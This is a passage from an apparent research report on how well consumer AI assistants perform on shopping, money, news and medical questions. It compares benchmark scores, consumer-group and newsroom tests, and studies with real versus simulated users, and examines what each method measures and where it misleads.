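A result scores zero on every component if its output file breaks the required format, even if the advice in it is sound. Six inexpensive configurations produced no valid file in 7.1% of runs, compared with 0.3% for four of the strongest. Someone shopping for a bag wouldn't mind a missing field in a data file, so the test may make cheap models look worse as shopping assistants than they are.

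On a sample of 25 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol passed the same 32.0% with web search alone as it did when it could also operate web pages in a browser. This is some evidence that a consumer app's browser wouldn't have changed the results much, at least for tasks that end in advice and don't require a purchase.

### Where good results lose marks

A component score of 4 out of 5 can make a result fail, so the researchers examined every component that scored below 5. In the four strong configurations, 57% of components scored below 5, and most of those lost a single point. In the six inexpensive configurations, 76% did, often with larger losses. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, sorted the reasons for the lost points into types and agreed with the researchers' own labels in 92 of 100 cases.

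The strong configurations lost most of their marks on research, most often for claiming more than the cited page supported. In one task, a bookstore wanted sourced ideas for attracting readers to its newsletter. Claude Opus 5.5 proposed rewarding people who referred a friend, with prizes ranging from a public thank-you to store credit. The page it cited mentioned only the thank-you. Store credit may be a good idea, but the bookseller would wrongly believe the source had recommended it.

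This fault was more common in the strong configurations than in the inexpensive ones (9.1 versus 5.4 per 100 components). The inexpensive ones more often failed to find what the user had asked for, or found the wrong kind of thing. For example, when asked to compare offers for a pair of trainers from the brand's own shop and major retailers, Claude Haiku 5.5 returned five offers from one retailer.

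Models also left out things they had found. One user wanted official US wage figures for software developers as a proxy for machine-learning engineers' wages. The government's category also includes software testers, which makes the figures harder to interpret. GPT-6.1 Sol found this during its research but didn't mention it in the table or the summary. In the strong configurations, more than half the marks lost on unstated needs were lost because the model had considered a point but failed to report it clearly to the user. A better search tool wouldn't fix these omissions, but having the agent check its answer against its notes before finishing might.

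### Losing points for invented facts

*The AI Consumer Index (ACE)*, from December 2025, treats unsupported claims more harshly. It has 400 cases, 100 each in shopping, food, gaming and DIY. The 47 people who wrote them included personal shoppers, chefs, professional gamers and tradespeople. Mercor keeps the cases secret so that developers can't train on them, but has published 80 similar ones and its grading software.

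One published case concerns a school concierge in Halifax, Canada, whose brother's gaming computer has broken. He asks for two laptops that can run Total War: WARHAMMER 2 without lag, on a budget of $800 after tax. The rubric defines "without lag" as minimum scores on standard tests of the processor and graphics card. Any laptops that reach those scores are acceptable, so the rubric doesn't need to list correct models.

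Each criterion is pass or fail, and every rubric has at least one hurdle, a criterion that the answer must meet before it can earn points for any others. The price limit is the hurdle for the laptops. Without hurdles, an answer that recommended two fast laptops over the price limit could get most of the points.

For shopping and gaming, the grader then applies up to three steps to each criterion:

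1. If the answer doesn't meet the criterion, it scores 0.
2. If it does, and the criterion needs no source, it scores 1.
3. If the criterion needs a source, it scores 1 when the retrieved web pages support the claim and loses 1 when they don't.

Eight of the nine laptop criteria require a source. Suppose an answer appears to meet all nine, but nothing supports its claims about memory and storage. It earns seven points, loses two for the unsupported claims, and scores 5 out of 9, or 56%. An answer that left out those two specifications would score 7 out of 9, or 78%. Omitting a fact therefore scores better than inventing one, whereas an ordinary rubric that only awarded points would reward a lucky or plausible guess.

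The penalty relies on software to read the source. ACE's makers noticed a few errors in these checks, which they attribute to the variety of websites. *EverydayBench* marks an unreadable page as unverified, but ACE has no such category, so an assistant could lose a point for a correct price if the software misreads the shop's page. The ACE paper also doesn't report how often its grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with people.

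The wording of a criterion can introduce errors too. The concierge's budget is $800 after tax, but the criterion requires laptops that cost CAD $800 or less and doesn't mention tax. A grader could pass a $790 laptop that the brothers can't afford once the shop adds tax.

ACE also handles unstated wishes differently from *EverydayBench*. Its experts first wrote simple requests, but the models often left out prices and purchase links that the experts had expected. For most food, gaming and shopping cases, ACE therefore added a sentence telling the model to state whether each recommendation met each requirement and, for gaming and shopping, to include sources or links and prices. This is fairer to the models, but it tests them with an unusually explicit user and doesn't show whether they would include prices without being asked.

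### Old scores and a commercial publisher

For the published ACE scores, Mercor tested ten models through APIs in late November 2025, with web search on. GPT-5 came first with 56.1%. The best shopping score was 45.4%, by o3 Pro. The models scored between 68% and 82% for returning the right number of products, but their average scores on prices ranged from -28% for Gemini 3 Pro to 23% for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 passed 70.8% of all source checks, and Gemini 3 Pro passed 38.0%.

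These figures are a year old, so they are weak evidence of how current assistants perform. Mercor also seems to have stopped using ACE. By November 2026, ACE was absent from Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology*, which lists the tests the company runs, and the leaderboards in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* mostly covered professional work, coding and academic questions. The 80 practice cases are still on Hugging Face, so anyone could test newer models on them, but the results wouldn't be directly comparable with scores on the hidden 400.

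Even the original ranking needs to be read carefully. *Introducing the AI Consumer Index* (Foody, 2025), Mercor's launch announcement, attributes the 56.1% score to GPT-5.1, while the technical paper attributes it to GPT-5 and lists GPT-5.1 at 55.1%. Scores for the same model on the same case also had an average standard deviation of 16.4 points over eight attempts, so a shopper who tried one of these prompts once could easily have got the wrong impression of the model.

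Mercor has a commercial interest in the results. According to its *Frontier data for frontier AI*, the top five AI labs use its services, so it probably ranks its own customers. A benchmark on which every model does badly also helps advertise the training data Mercor sells. This doesn't make the scores wrong. Outsiders can inspect the method and the practice cases, which is more than OpenAI allows with LifeVal, but they can't check whether the hidden cases are equally sound.

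### When the right answer is to buy nothing

Both ACE and *EverydayBench* mostly reward an assistant for delivering something. A newer test from Visa (2026) also rewards declining to buy when no product is suitable. In its 15 shopping challenges, such as buying a television or a laptop, the model has to find out what a customer needs through conversation. A correct decision counts only if the model has learned enough to justify it.

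This approach would suit the bag request well. A shopper who needs a 60-litre waterproof bag may not find one for $75, and an assistant that says so is more helpful than one that recommends a bag that leaks.

Visa tested 22 models from 12 companies. Overall, the models passed 57.2% of attempts; the best models passed 82.2% and the worst 28.9%. These figures can't be compared with those from ACE or *EverydayBench* because the tasks and pass rules differ. Visa earns money from card payments and wants companies to build shopping agents, so it too has a commercial interest in the subject.

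## What have consumer organisations and journalists found in the finished products?

Consumer organisations and newsrooms have found that popular assistants often summarise a subject well but also make mistakes that could cost users money. These groups test the finished products, so their findings also cover search results, pictures and advertising. Their samples are usually small.

### Forty questions for six tools

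In September 2025, Which? tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above some search results. Researchers asked 40 common questions about money, law, health, diet, consumer rights and travel. They used a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) with a British internet address. Between runs they restored it to a saved state and opened a clean browser, so that earlier questions couldn't influence later answers.

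Experts, including staff from the organisation's money and legal helplines, marked each reply for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility. Ethical responsibility covered warnings, such as a prominent suggestion to see a doctor alongside health advice. Which? then combined the marks into a score out of 100 for each tool. The table also gives the results of a smaller test from 2026.

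| Tool | 2025, 40 questions on four subjects | 2026, 15 questions on money |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71% | 60% |
| Google AI Overviews | 70% | 63% |
| Gemini | 69% | 68% |
| Copilot | 68% | 66% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 60% |
| Meta AI | 55% | not tested |

In the 2025 Which? test, the top four tools were within three points of each other, which is too close to rank them. Mercor found that the scores of repeated answers to the same shopping or cooking request had a standard deviation of about 16 points. If answers in the Which? test varied as much, chance would typically change the gap between two tools by almost four points. Meta AI more clearly came last, nine points behind the next tool.

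Google displayed an AI Overview for only 28 of the 40 questions. Which? adjusted the AI Overviews score in proportion and considers it comparable with the others, but it is comparable only if the 12 missing questions were about as hard as the rest. If Google tends to leave out an overview when a question is difficult or sensitive, the adjusted score is too high.

Which? also surveyed 4,189 British adults. ChatGPT was the tool they used most, although it came second to last in the test. About half the respondents searched the web with AI, and 47% of those people trusted the results to a "great" or "reasonable" extent.

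### Two costly answers

The researchers put a deliberate mistake in one question: "How should I invest my £25k annual ISA allowance?" An ISA, or individual savings account, shelters savings and investments from tax, and the limit was £20,000 a year. ChatGPT and Copilot gave investment advice without correcting the figure. Someone who followed that advice could have paid in £5,000 too much and broken the tax authority's rules.

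An exam question might not reveal this fault. A model could correctly answer "£20,000" when asked for the annual ISA allowance, yet fail to check the figure in a user's question against it. Real users get such figures wrong by accident, and those who do are the least likely to spot the error in the reply.

In another case, the researchers asked how to check their tax code and claim a refund from HM Revenue and Customs. ChatGPT and Perplexity linked to the government's free service, but also to companies that claim refunds on a customer's behalf. Which? warns that these companies are notorious for high fees and extra charges, and says it has received reports of some submitting fraudulent or deliberately incomplete claims.

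Each link could have matched its description, so a model grader that only compared claims with their sources might have passed the answer. The experts marked it down because they knew how these companies operate. The fault may have started in the search results rather than the model. Which? had earlier found similar companies, which offered help with US visas, advertising around ordinary Google results.

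Several answers about consumer rights contained errors that only someone familiar with British rules would notice. Google's AI Overviews and Meta AI told people with slow broadband that they could leave any contract without a penalty, although this right applies only if the provider has signed a voluntary code. Gemini advised withholding payment from a builder after bad work, which Which? warns could put the customer in breach of contract. Copilot cited Which? on a travel question and then gave different advice.

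### The companies' replies

Google responded that Gemini reminds users to check its answers and recommends professional advice on legal, medical and financial matters. Microsoft said people can use the links in Copilot's answers to verify them. Meta didn't comment, and Perplexity didn't respond.

These replies are reasonable, but a general reminder wouldn't have told the saver that the £25,000 figure was wrong. Checking every claim also uses up much of the time an assistant is supposed to save.

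OpenAI recommended selecting ChatGPT's built-in search tool for research on consumer products, and described GPT-5, by then its default model, as its most accurate so far. Which? noted that search options are often off by default, so many people would never have turned them on. Whether a product test should use search depends on whether it is meant to show what ChatGPT could do for a careful user or what most people got with the default settings.

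### Fifteen questions about money

For its 2026 test, Which? put 15 personal-finance questions to the free versions of five tools. It chose the questions from search trends and based its marking partly on HELM, Stanford University's framework for evaluating models. Researchers gave up to 20 marks each for accuracy, honesty, relevance and usefulness, clarity and context, and ethical responsibility.

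Perplexity fell from first place to joint last, but this doesn't mean it got worse, because the questions were different, they covered only one of the four earlier subjects, and Which? had changed the criteria. Much of Perplexity's low score came from ethical responsibility, where it got 47% and Gemini got 69%. Without that criterion, Perplexity would have finished about a point above ChatGPT, and Gemini's lead over Copilot would almost have disappeared. The accuracy marks, which are the most relevant for readers who care mainly about correct facts, ranged from 58% for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 67% for Gemini.

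The tools did best on questions with settled answers that are easy to find online, such as how equity release works or how much the state pension pays. They did worse when the facts had changed. ChatGPT sent people looking for a lost pension to the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists, and Copilot and AI Overviews gave capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024. ChatGPT also recommended a product that didn't exist when asked for the best savings rates.

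Which? also tested whether the tools would ask for missing information. The researchers asked how much they could borrow for a mortgage and, if a tool asked for details, described an employed person with a £35,000 salary and a £10,000 deposit. ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity asked for both figures, while Gemini and AI Overviews initially asked only for the salary. The tools generally did well, but this test is much easier than *AppWorld-UL* because anyone who has applied for a mortgage would expect these questions.

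The assistants were worse at working out where the user lived. When a question about travel insurance for existing medical conditions didn't mention Britain, ChatGPT and Gemini replied that insurers look back 60 to 180 days. British insurers usually ask about conditions from at least the past two to five years. A traveller who relied on the shorter period might leave out an illness from last year and have a claim refused.

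Testing the model alone would not reveal one of Copilot's faults. When asked how to sell a home quickly, Copilot showed a sponsored link to a company that buys homes for cash, often for less than their market value.

Google objected that 15 queries aren't a representative sample. This is a good objection to the ranking, because one disastrous answer could lower a tool's overall score by four or five points. It matters less for individual errors, since one invented savings account is enough to show that ChatGPT can invent one. OpenAI reported different results from its own tests with search switched on. Search was probably also on for at least some of the Which? questions, because some of ChatGPT's answers linked to Reddit and American websites. Without repeated runs, nobody can tell whether the results differed because of the settings, a newer model or ordinary variation.

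Which? has an interest in the outcome because it also sells money advice to its members and described the test as a contest between its journalists and the chatbots. However, readers can check many of the errors against official sources.

### News answers marked by journalists

The largest test of this kind concerns the news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC and 21 other broadcasters in 18 countries. They asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions between May 24 and June 10, 2025. The questions came from real searches, such as "Why did Justin Trudeau resign?", and most of the broadcasters translated them into their own languages.

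271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them. They judged accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, context, and whether the assistant had added opinions to a broadcaster's reporting. On each criterion, they rated the answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. A significant inaccuracy was one that could materially mislead a reader. They judged each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it.

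At least one significant issue appeared in 45% of answers, and 81% had at least a minor one. The results by assistant were:

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini's poor result was therefore mostly due to sourcing problems. All four assistants had significant accuracy issues in 18% to 22% of answers, so the study gives no good reason to prefer one of them for accuracy.

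Old information caused many of the errors. Pope Francis died in April 2025, and Leo XIV succeeded him. In late May, the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked Copilot who the pope was. Its answer named Francis but also gave the date of his death. When the BBC asked about bird flu, Copilot cited a 2006 article and answered that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. In both cases, the assistant had a source that implied its answer was out of date.

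Some questions were much harder than others. Journalists found significant issues other than sourcing in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, but in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The 45% figure therefore depends on which 30 questions were asked.

The broadcasters' wording may also have affected the sourcing results. They began each question with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible", which few ordinary users would type. This sometimes backfired. When asked in Swedish to use sources from the Finnish broadcaster Yle, ChatGPT cited the Wikipedia page about Yle in its answer about the pope. The broadcasters had also lifted the technical blocks that many of them use to stop AI companies from accessing their articles, which gave the assistants better access than usual. These test conditions could have raised or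 lowered the error rate.

The significant issues journalists recorded are more trustworthy than their other ratings, because project teams checked that the evidence supported each one. This should have removed many false alarms, but a serious error that the journalist overlooked could still have gone unnoticed. The published method gives no figure for how often two journalists would give the same answer the same rating.

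The broadcasters also have a stake in the findings, because they want AI companies to credit their work more clearly and give them control over its use. Both are recommendations in the report. Hiding the assistants' names guards against favouring one company over another, but not against a general dislike of AI summaries.

### Did the news answers improve?

Between the BBC's earlier round in December 2024 and this one, the share of its answers with significant issues fell from 51% (of 362) to 37% (of 237), a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance. The share with significant accuracy issues fell from 31% to 25%, which chance could explain.

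Two other changes complicate the comparison. In the earlier round, the BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, which might be expected to do better than the free ones. But the later round had fewer questions about fast-moving stories, which are harder for assistants, because the broadcasters had to choose the questions further in advance. The products probably improved, but the 14-point fall is a poor measure of how much.

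The products had changed again before the EBU published its results in October 2025, with ChatGPT's free version moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 45% figure in July 2026. The EBU and BBC don't appear to have published another round of results.

Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a similar, later audit that tested six commercial chatbots on emerging news. It found large differences between regions, and that imperfect prompts easily disrupted the answers. The second finding suggests that well-formed questions like the EBU's may make assistants look more reliable than they are for someone who half-remembers a headline.

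### Testing with false claims

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tests chatbots with questions chosen to be difficult. In January 2026 it tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims that were spreading online. The chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). This is a useful measure of how well chatbots resist misinformation, but not of how often their ordinary news answers are false, because most people's questions don't involve a false claim.

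NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, non-responses fell from 31% to zero, according to NewsGuard figures quoted by the EBU. The share of answers that corrected the false claim must therefore have risen too, from about 51% to 65%. Both shares rose because the chatbots had stopped declining to answer.

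The choice of month affects the comparison almost as much as the choice of year. In NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), the rate for July 2025 was 20%, so comparing August 2024 with July 2025 instead of August 2025 would have shown hardly any increase. With only ten claims, as in the 2026 tests, one claim that every chatbot repeats adds ten percentage points to the result. A monthly figure can also jump because that month's rumours were more convincing, even if no chatbot has changed.

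*Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) describes a NewsGuard audit that tested 11 AI tools on the same ten false pro-China claims in Mandarin and English. The tools repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. Lin and Blachez attribute the gap to the different sources available in each language. Ten claims on one subject can't establish how large the gap would be elsewhere, but they give a reason to doubt that an assistant tested in English will do equally well in another language.

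### Wrong pictures and slow apps

Consumer Reports reviewers also look at what appears on the screen. For *Can You Use AI to Help You Buy a Car?*, car reporter Keith Barry asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for the most reliable three-row SUV, then asked them to compare their suggestions with alternatives.

The assistants almost always included the Toyota Grand Highlander Hybrid, a very reliable choice, and explained it well. But ChatGPT sometimes showed pictures of the wrong car, and it recommended a Lexus hybrid that doesn't exist. All three produced attractive comparison tables that mixed up model years, a serious fault because one of the cars had recently been redesigned. A buyer could easily assume from the neat layout that somebody had checked the contents.

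Gemini gave the Lexus GX's Consumer Reports reliability score as 100 out of 100, when the real score was 46. It cited an older Autoblog article about used SUVs, which drew on several sources, including Consumer Reports. Gemini misread the article and then applied the result to a new car. Because the answer named both Consumer Reports and Autoblog, a shopper would have had little reason to doubt it.

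For some specifications, ChatGPT relied on a website presented as a church, a clothing shop, a cryptocurrency exchange, a pawn shop and a zombie response team. Asking the assistants to use only primary sources improved the answers, so the problem was partly due to Barry's original request, which he had kept vague to imitate an average user.

The article doesn't give error rates or the number of times Barry asked each question. It uses Consumer Reports' own ratings to measure reliability, and compares the three assistants with AskCR, the organisation's own AI adviser for members. These points limit any ranking of the assistants, but they don't affect the plain errors, such as the car that doesn't exist.

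Voice assistants also depend on parts of the product other than the model. When a user asks Alexa+, Amazon's newer AI voice assistant, to turn off the lights, the device connection has to work too. Cohen (2026), in *One Year In, Your AI Voice Assistant Still Can't Do Its Job*, reports that Consumer Reports found Alexa+'s controls buggy and its companion app slower and harder to use than rival smart-home apps. This account is second-hand, apparently machine-written, and includes no measurements. The complaint is still a good example of a fault that a better model might not fix, because understanding requests better doesn't make the app faster.

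### A few prompts and one reviewer

Press reviews usually appear much sooner than studies like the EBU's. Tom's Guide's *I tested ChatGPT-6 vs Meta Muse with 5 everyday prompts* came out on September 27, 2026, less than three weeks after Muse's release. Five prompts can reveal an obvious fault or a difference in style, but they are a weak basis for naming a winner. If two equally good assistants had an even chance of winning each prompt, one would still win at least four of the five prompts in 37.5% of contests.

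The article's opening also describes the assistant Muse as Meta's latest model, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the result shows which company has the better model.

Radochia's comparison of Muse and Dots is more informative about daily use because it involved recurring tasks and a real inbox. Muse found several emails that Radochia had overlooked, so it can do this for at least one person. The comparison doesn't show how often Muse misses important emails. To measure that, Radochia would have had to read the whole inbox and count the messages that both had missed.

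The review also covers things that a pass rate leaves out, such as whether a user would trust the assistant to make a booking. Radochia could adjust how often Muse sent alerts, found its suggestions useful and spent a few dollars on eBay because of them. For the drive to Florida, Muse chose hotels within the budget and opened their reservation pages, but Radochia didn't trust it to complete the bookings.

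Radochia found Dots more versatile than Muse and just as good at the eBay searches and emails, but decided to stay with Muse for the time being. Price was a major reason, but less than three weeks after the review appeared, OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers on its cheaper plan.

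## Do ordinary users get the help that automated tests predict?

Ordinary users often get less help than automated tests predict, because the result also depends on what they tell the assistant and what they do with its reply. Experts who mark an assistant's answers, as Which? does, can judge whether the advice is good, but not whether someone with less knowledge would have asked the right question or followed the right part of the answer.

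A person asking about a headache may not mention that it began within seconds, because they don't know this can be a sign of bleeding around the brain. They may assume the mildest of four possible causes the assistant lists, stop after the first reply, or trust a wrong answer because it sounds certain. Most automated tests miss these problems because they give the model all the facts and score only its output.

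### Ten patients and three models

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a member of the public has to relay the facts to the model. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and agreed on the best of five courses of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Each scenario contained irrelevant details, so a reader had to work out what mattered.

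Between August and October 2024, the Oxford team randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to four groups. Three groups chatted with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The fourth group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service website. Participants played the patient in up to two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. Each group produced 600 responses.

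The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models:

| Model | Right course of action, alone | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned a relevant condition when chatting with a participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high in the group without a model, which implies a rate of at most about 48%. All four groups chose the right course of action about 43% of the time.

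The models mentioned a relevant condition less often in conversation than when they had the full scenario, and participants left many of the correct suggestions out of their answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, barely better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

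The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the first message left out necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and so got narrow replies. One justified a decision by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident".

The models made mistakes too. Two users described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

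The participants were acting out written cases, without the pain or fear that might make a real patient more careful. The scoring may also exaggerate the loss. A response counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed more would have had more chances to match. The choice among five courses of action doesn't have this problem, and GPT-4o and Command R+ also did significantly better on it alone than with people. Llama 3's smaller drop could be due to chance.

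Exam scores predicted these failures poorly. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition, while participants using that model scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

### Would a newer model help?

The three models, all now old, already named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when they had the full scenario, so more medical knowledge could raise that figure only slightly. To help users more, a newer model would have to get more facts from them and make its advice easier to use.

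Google tested the first of these with an assistant built on its Gemini models. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users to five versions of the assistant, and the users described their own symptoms. One version let them lead the conversation, while the other four asked follow-up questions, such as when the symptoms began or what made them worse.

The researchers checked whether the assistant's five suggested diagnoses included the one the participant reported getting from a healthcare provider. The versions of the assistant that asked questions were about 28% more accurate on average than the one that let users lead the conversation. The two versions that followed the standard questions doctors learn were right in 77.5% of cases, compared with 72.1% for the two that chose their own questions, though this difference could be due to chance.

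This is good evidence that an assistant can reduce the first loss by interviewing the user. Breda and colleagues scored the assistant's list, not what the participants concluded from it, so their results don't show whether interviewing also reduces the second. The comparison also relies on people reporting their diagnoses correctly.

Users with medical training can gain a lot. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 participants, students who had a model chose the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. The cases differed from Oxford's, but medical students are better able than ordinary users to give the model the relevant findings and recognise a good suggestion.

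### Exam questions as conversations

Medicine could be an unusually difficult case because symptoms are hard to describe. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) looked for the same effect with 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from the MMLU benchmark. Paid participants had to chat with GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B before answering, but could otherwise use it as they liked. Some tried each question on their own first. The researchers also gave each model every question 50 times without a person involved.

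The model's score when tested alone was a poor guide to how well people did with it. When the model had to reply with a single letter, as on many leaderboards, its accuracy in a subject differed from the accuracy of people using it by 21 percentage points on average. Letting the model answer freely reduced the difference to 10 points. Across individual questions, the correlation between the model's accuracy when answering freely and the accuracy of people using it was only about 0.45. If talking to a person had made no difference, the correlation would have been between 0.88 and 0.94.

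The gap between the models was also smaller when people used them. GPT-4o led Llama by 25 points when each model answered alone, but by 9 points when participants went straight to the chatbot and 5 when they tried the question first. Participants using GPT-4o were less accurate than the model alone on 57% of questions and more accurate on 15%. With Llama, they were less accurate on 39% and more accurate on 44%, partly because Llama made more mistakes for them to catch.

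Only 34% of conversations resembled the benchmark, meaning that the user copied the question almost exactly, got an answer and submitted it. More than 300 conversations ended in a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always answered correctly on its own. In 64% of these, GPT-4o never gave the user the right answer. The user had often asked a related question that left out something essential, such as a detail in a maths problem.

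Still, participants gained from the chatbot. Those who had tried a question first corrected 54% of their wrong answers after using it and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. The apparent conflict with the Oxford result may reflect different comparison groups. People working without a model in *ChatBench* were meant to rely on their own knowledge, while Oxford's could search the web. An assistant may well be more useful than no help but no more useful than a search engine.

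### Can a model play the user?

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so many tests use a simulated user. The audit of Wajo's test checked whether the simulated user followed its description, and found that 11% of its decisions were wrong. *UserProxyBench* (2026) makes a similar check on customer-service tasks. But a simulated user can follow its description perfectly and still behave unlike a person.

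Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing the patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than the human participants. They also varied too little, choosing the right course of action in either all ten runs or none for 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. How well they named the right conditions in a scenario was unrelated to how well people did.

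In *ChatBench*, adding an ordinary simulated user made predictions of real people's results less accurate. The correlation with those results was about 0.4 with the simulated user, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4o's free answers alone and 0.61 for Llama's. Chang and colleagues then trained the simulated user on their real conversations, which raised the correlations on questions it hadn't seen to 0.63 for GPT-4o and 0.65 for Llama. This was clearly better than using no simulated user for GPT-4o, but only slightly better for Llama.

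The largest comparison of real and simulated users on errands uses τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles customer requests for an airline or a shop, such as changing a flight or returning an order. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. The agent, which ran on GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulated users, up to 77.8% of the time.

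The simulated customers made the agent's job easier by giving complete information at the start, and they rarely complained when something went wrong. Only 1% of the messages from GPT-4o's simulated customer were short, compared with 29% of people's, and it was polite about three times as often as people were. More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating people.

Some of the gap may come from the study's method. The human participants were also playing a part, and one who forgot a detail of the instructions could make the agent fail τ-bench's automatic check. Participants considered the task a success in 70.6% of the runs that the check marked as failures. The evidence that simulated customers behave differently is therefore stronger than the estimate of how much they inflate success rates.

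*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated shoppers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Tests with simulated shoppers overstated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. Changing the model that played the user moved the success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The simulated results matched the real ones least well for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so a simulated test could miss problems that affect them most.

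Real customers can also leave. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compares simulations with 2,790 real sales conversations. After a sales pitch, simulated customers were still deliberating 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real customers. A test with such patient simulated customers would make a pushy shopping assistant look more successful than it is.

Bias in a simulated user can be hard to detect. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which the simulated user gave one agent more favourable feedback than the others. This changed the agents' scores and ranking, but none of four existing methods for checking simulated users detected the bias. Companies that build both an assistant and the simulated user that tests it could introduce such a bias without noticing.

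### Making simulated users less helpful

Telling a simulated user to be difficult does not necessarily make it more realistic. When Zhou and colleagues tried a prompt based on their findings, some habits became more human, but the overall match with real users got worse. Training models specifically to simulate users has also had unclear results. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes work in which models trained on real users' conversations lowered assistants' scores, and attributes this to greater realism. Zhou and colleagues also got lower scores with four specialised models, but they blame the models' trouble with following complex instructions. One model sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. A lower score is therefore poor evidence that a simulated user is realistic.

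Chopra, Ghate and colleagues, in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), searched automatically for realistic user behaviour. They began with a program that writes personas for the simulated user, such as a distracted commuter or a forgetful older person. The persona changes how the user communicates but not what they want. For example, the user might hold back the order number until the agent asks. The researchers measured 19 features of the resulting conversations, including message length and how often the user pushed back, and compared them with the same features in real conversations. A model then repeatedly revised the program to make the conversations more human and more varied.

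In a blind test, 16 people judged the new simulated users to be human 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real people and 46.5% for the standard simulated user. But simulated users that sound human might still make different decisions from real people.

Chopra and colleagues therefore trained two versions of an agent, one on conversations with the standard simulated user and the other on a mixture that included the new personas. They tested both with 36 people in 239 live chats. The success rate was 36.4% for the version trained on the mixture and 29.5% for the other, and the share of chats with unwanted actions was 10.2% compared with 18.6%. The paper's headline 23% improvement in success is relative, equal to a gain of 6.9 percentage points. With roughly 120 chats per version, chance could easily explain that gain and might explain the drop in unwanted actions. The experiment also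 tests whether the personas help train an agent, not whether they predict how an agent will score with people.

Simulated users can still be useful for comparing assistants. *MirrorBench* (2026) cites the SimulatorArena study, in which simulated users ranked assistants much as people did, though only on maths tutoring and document writing. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly with simulated users, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to see whether the ranking holds.

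### When the user's skill matters less

Assistants could make up for some of what users leave out by asking questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), Google compared an ordinary assistant with one designed to ask for context. The ordinary assistant asked no questions in 90.1% of its first replies, compared with 4.2% for the new one. Consumer products also ask questions, as they did in the Which? mortgage test. But Breda and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that all the major consumer assistants still let the user lead conversations about symptoms.

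Delegation removes another source of error. If a Dot reorders a takeaway, it can look up the address and the usual dish, so the user doesn't have to act on advice. This largely removes the second loss in the Oxford study, where people had a correct suggestion but didn't use it.

The first loss can remain even when the assistant does all the work, because much of the difficulty for agents in *AppWorld-UL* was in getting information from the user. Delegation also gives the user the new job of catching mistakes before they take effect. Requiring approval for a purchase makes it safer only if the user reads the basket and the total before approving.

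## When is one assistant's lead over another real?

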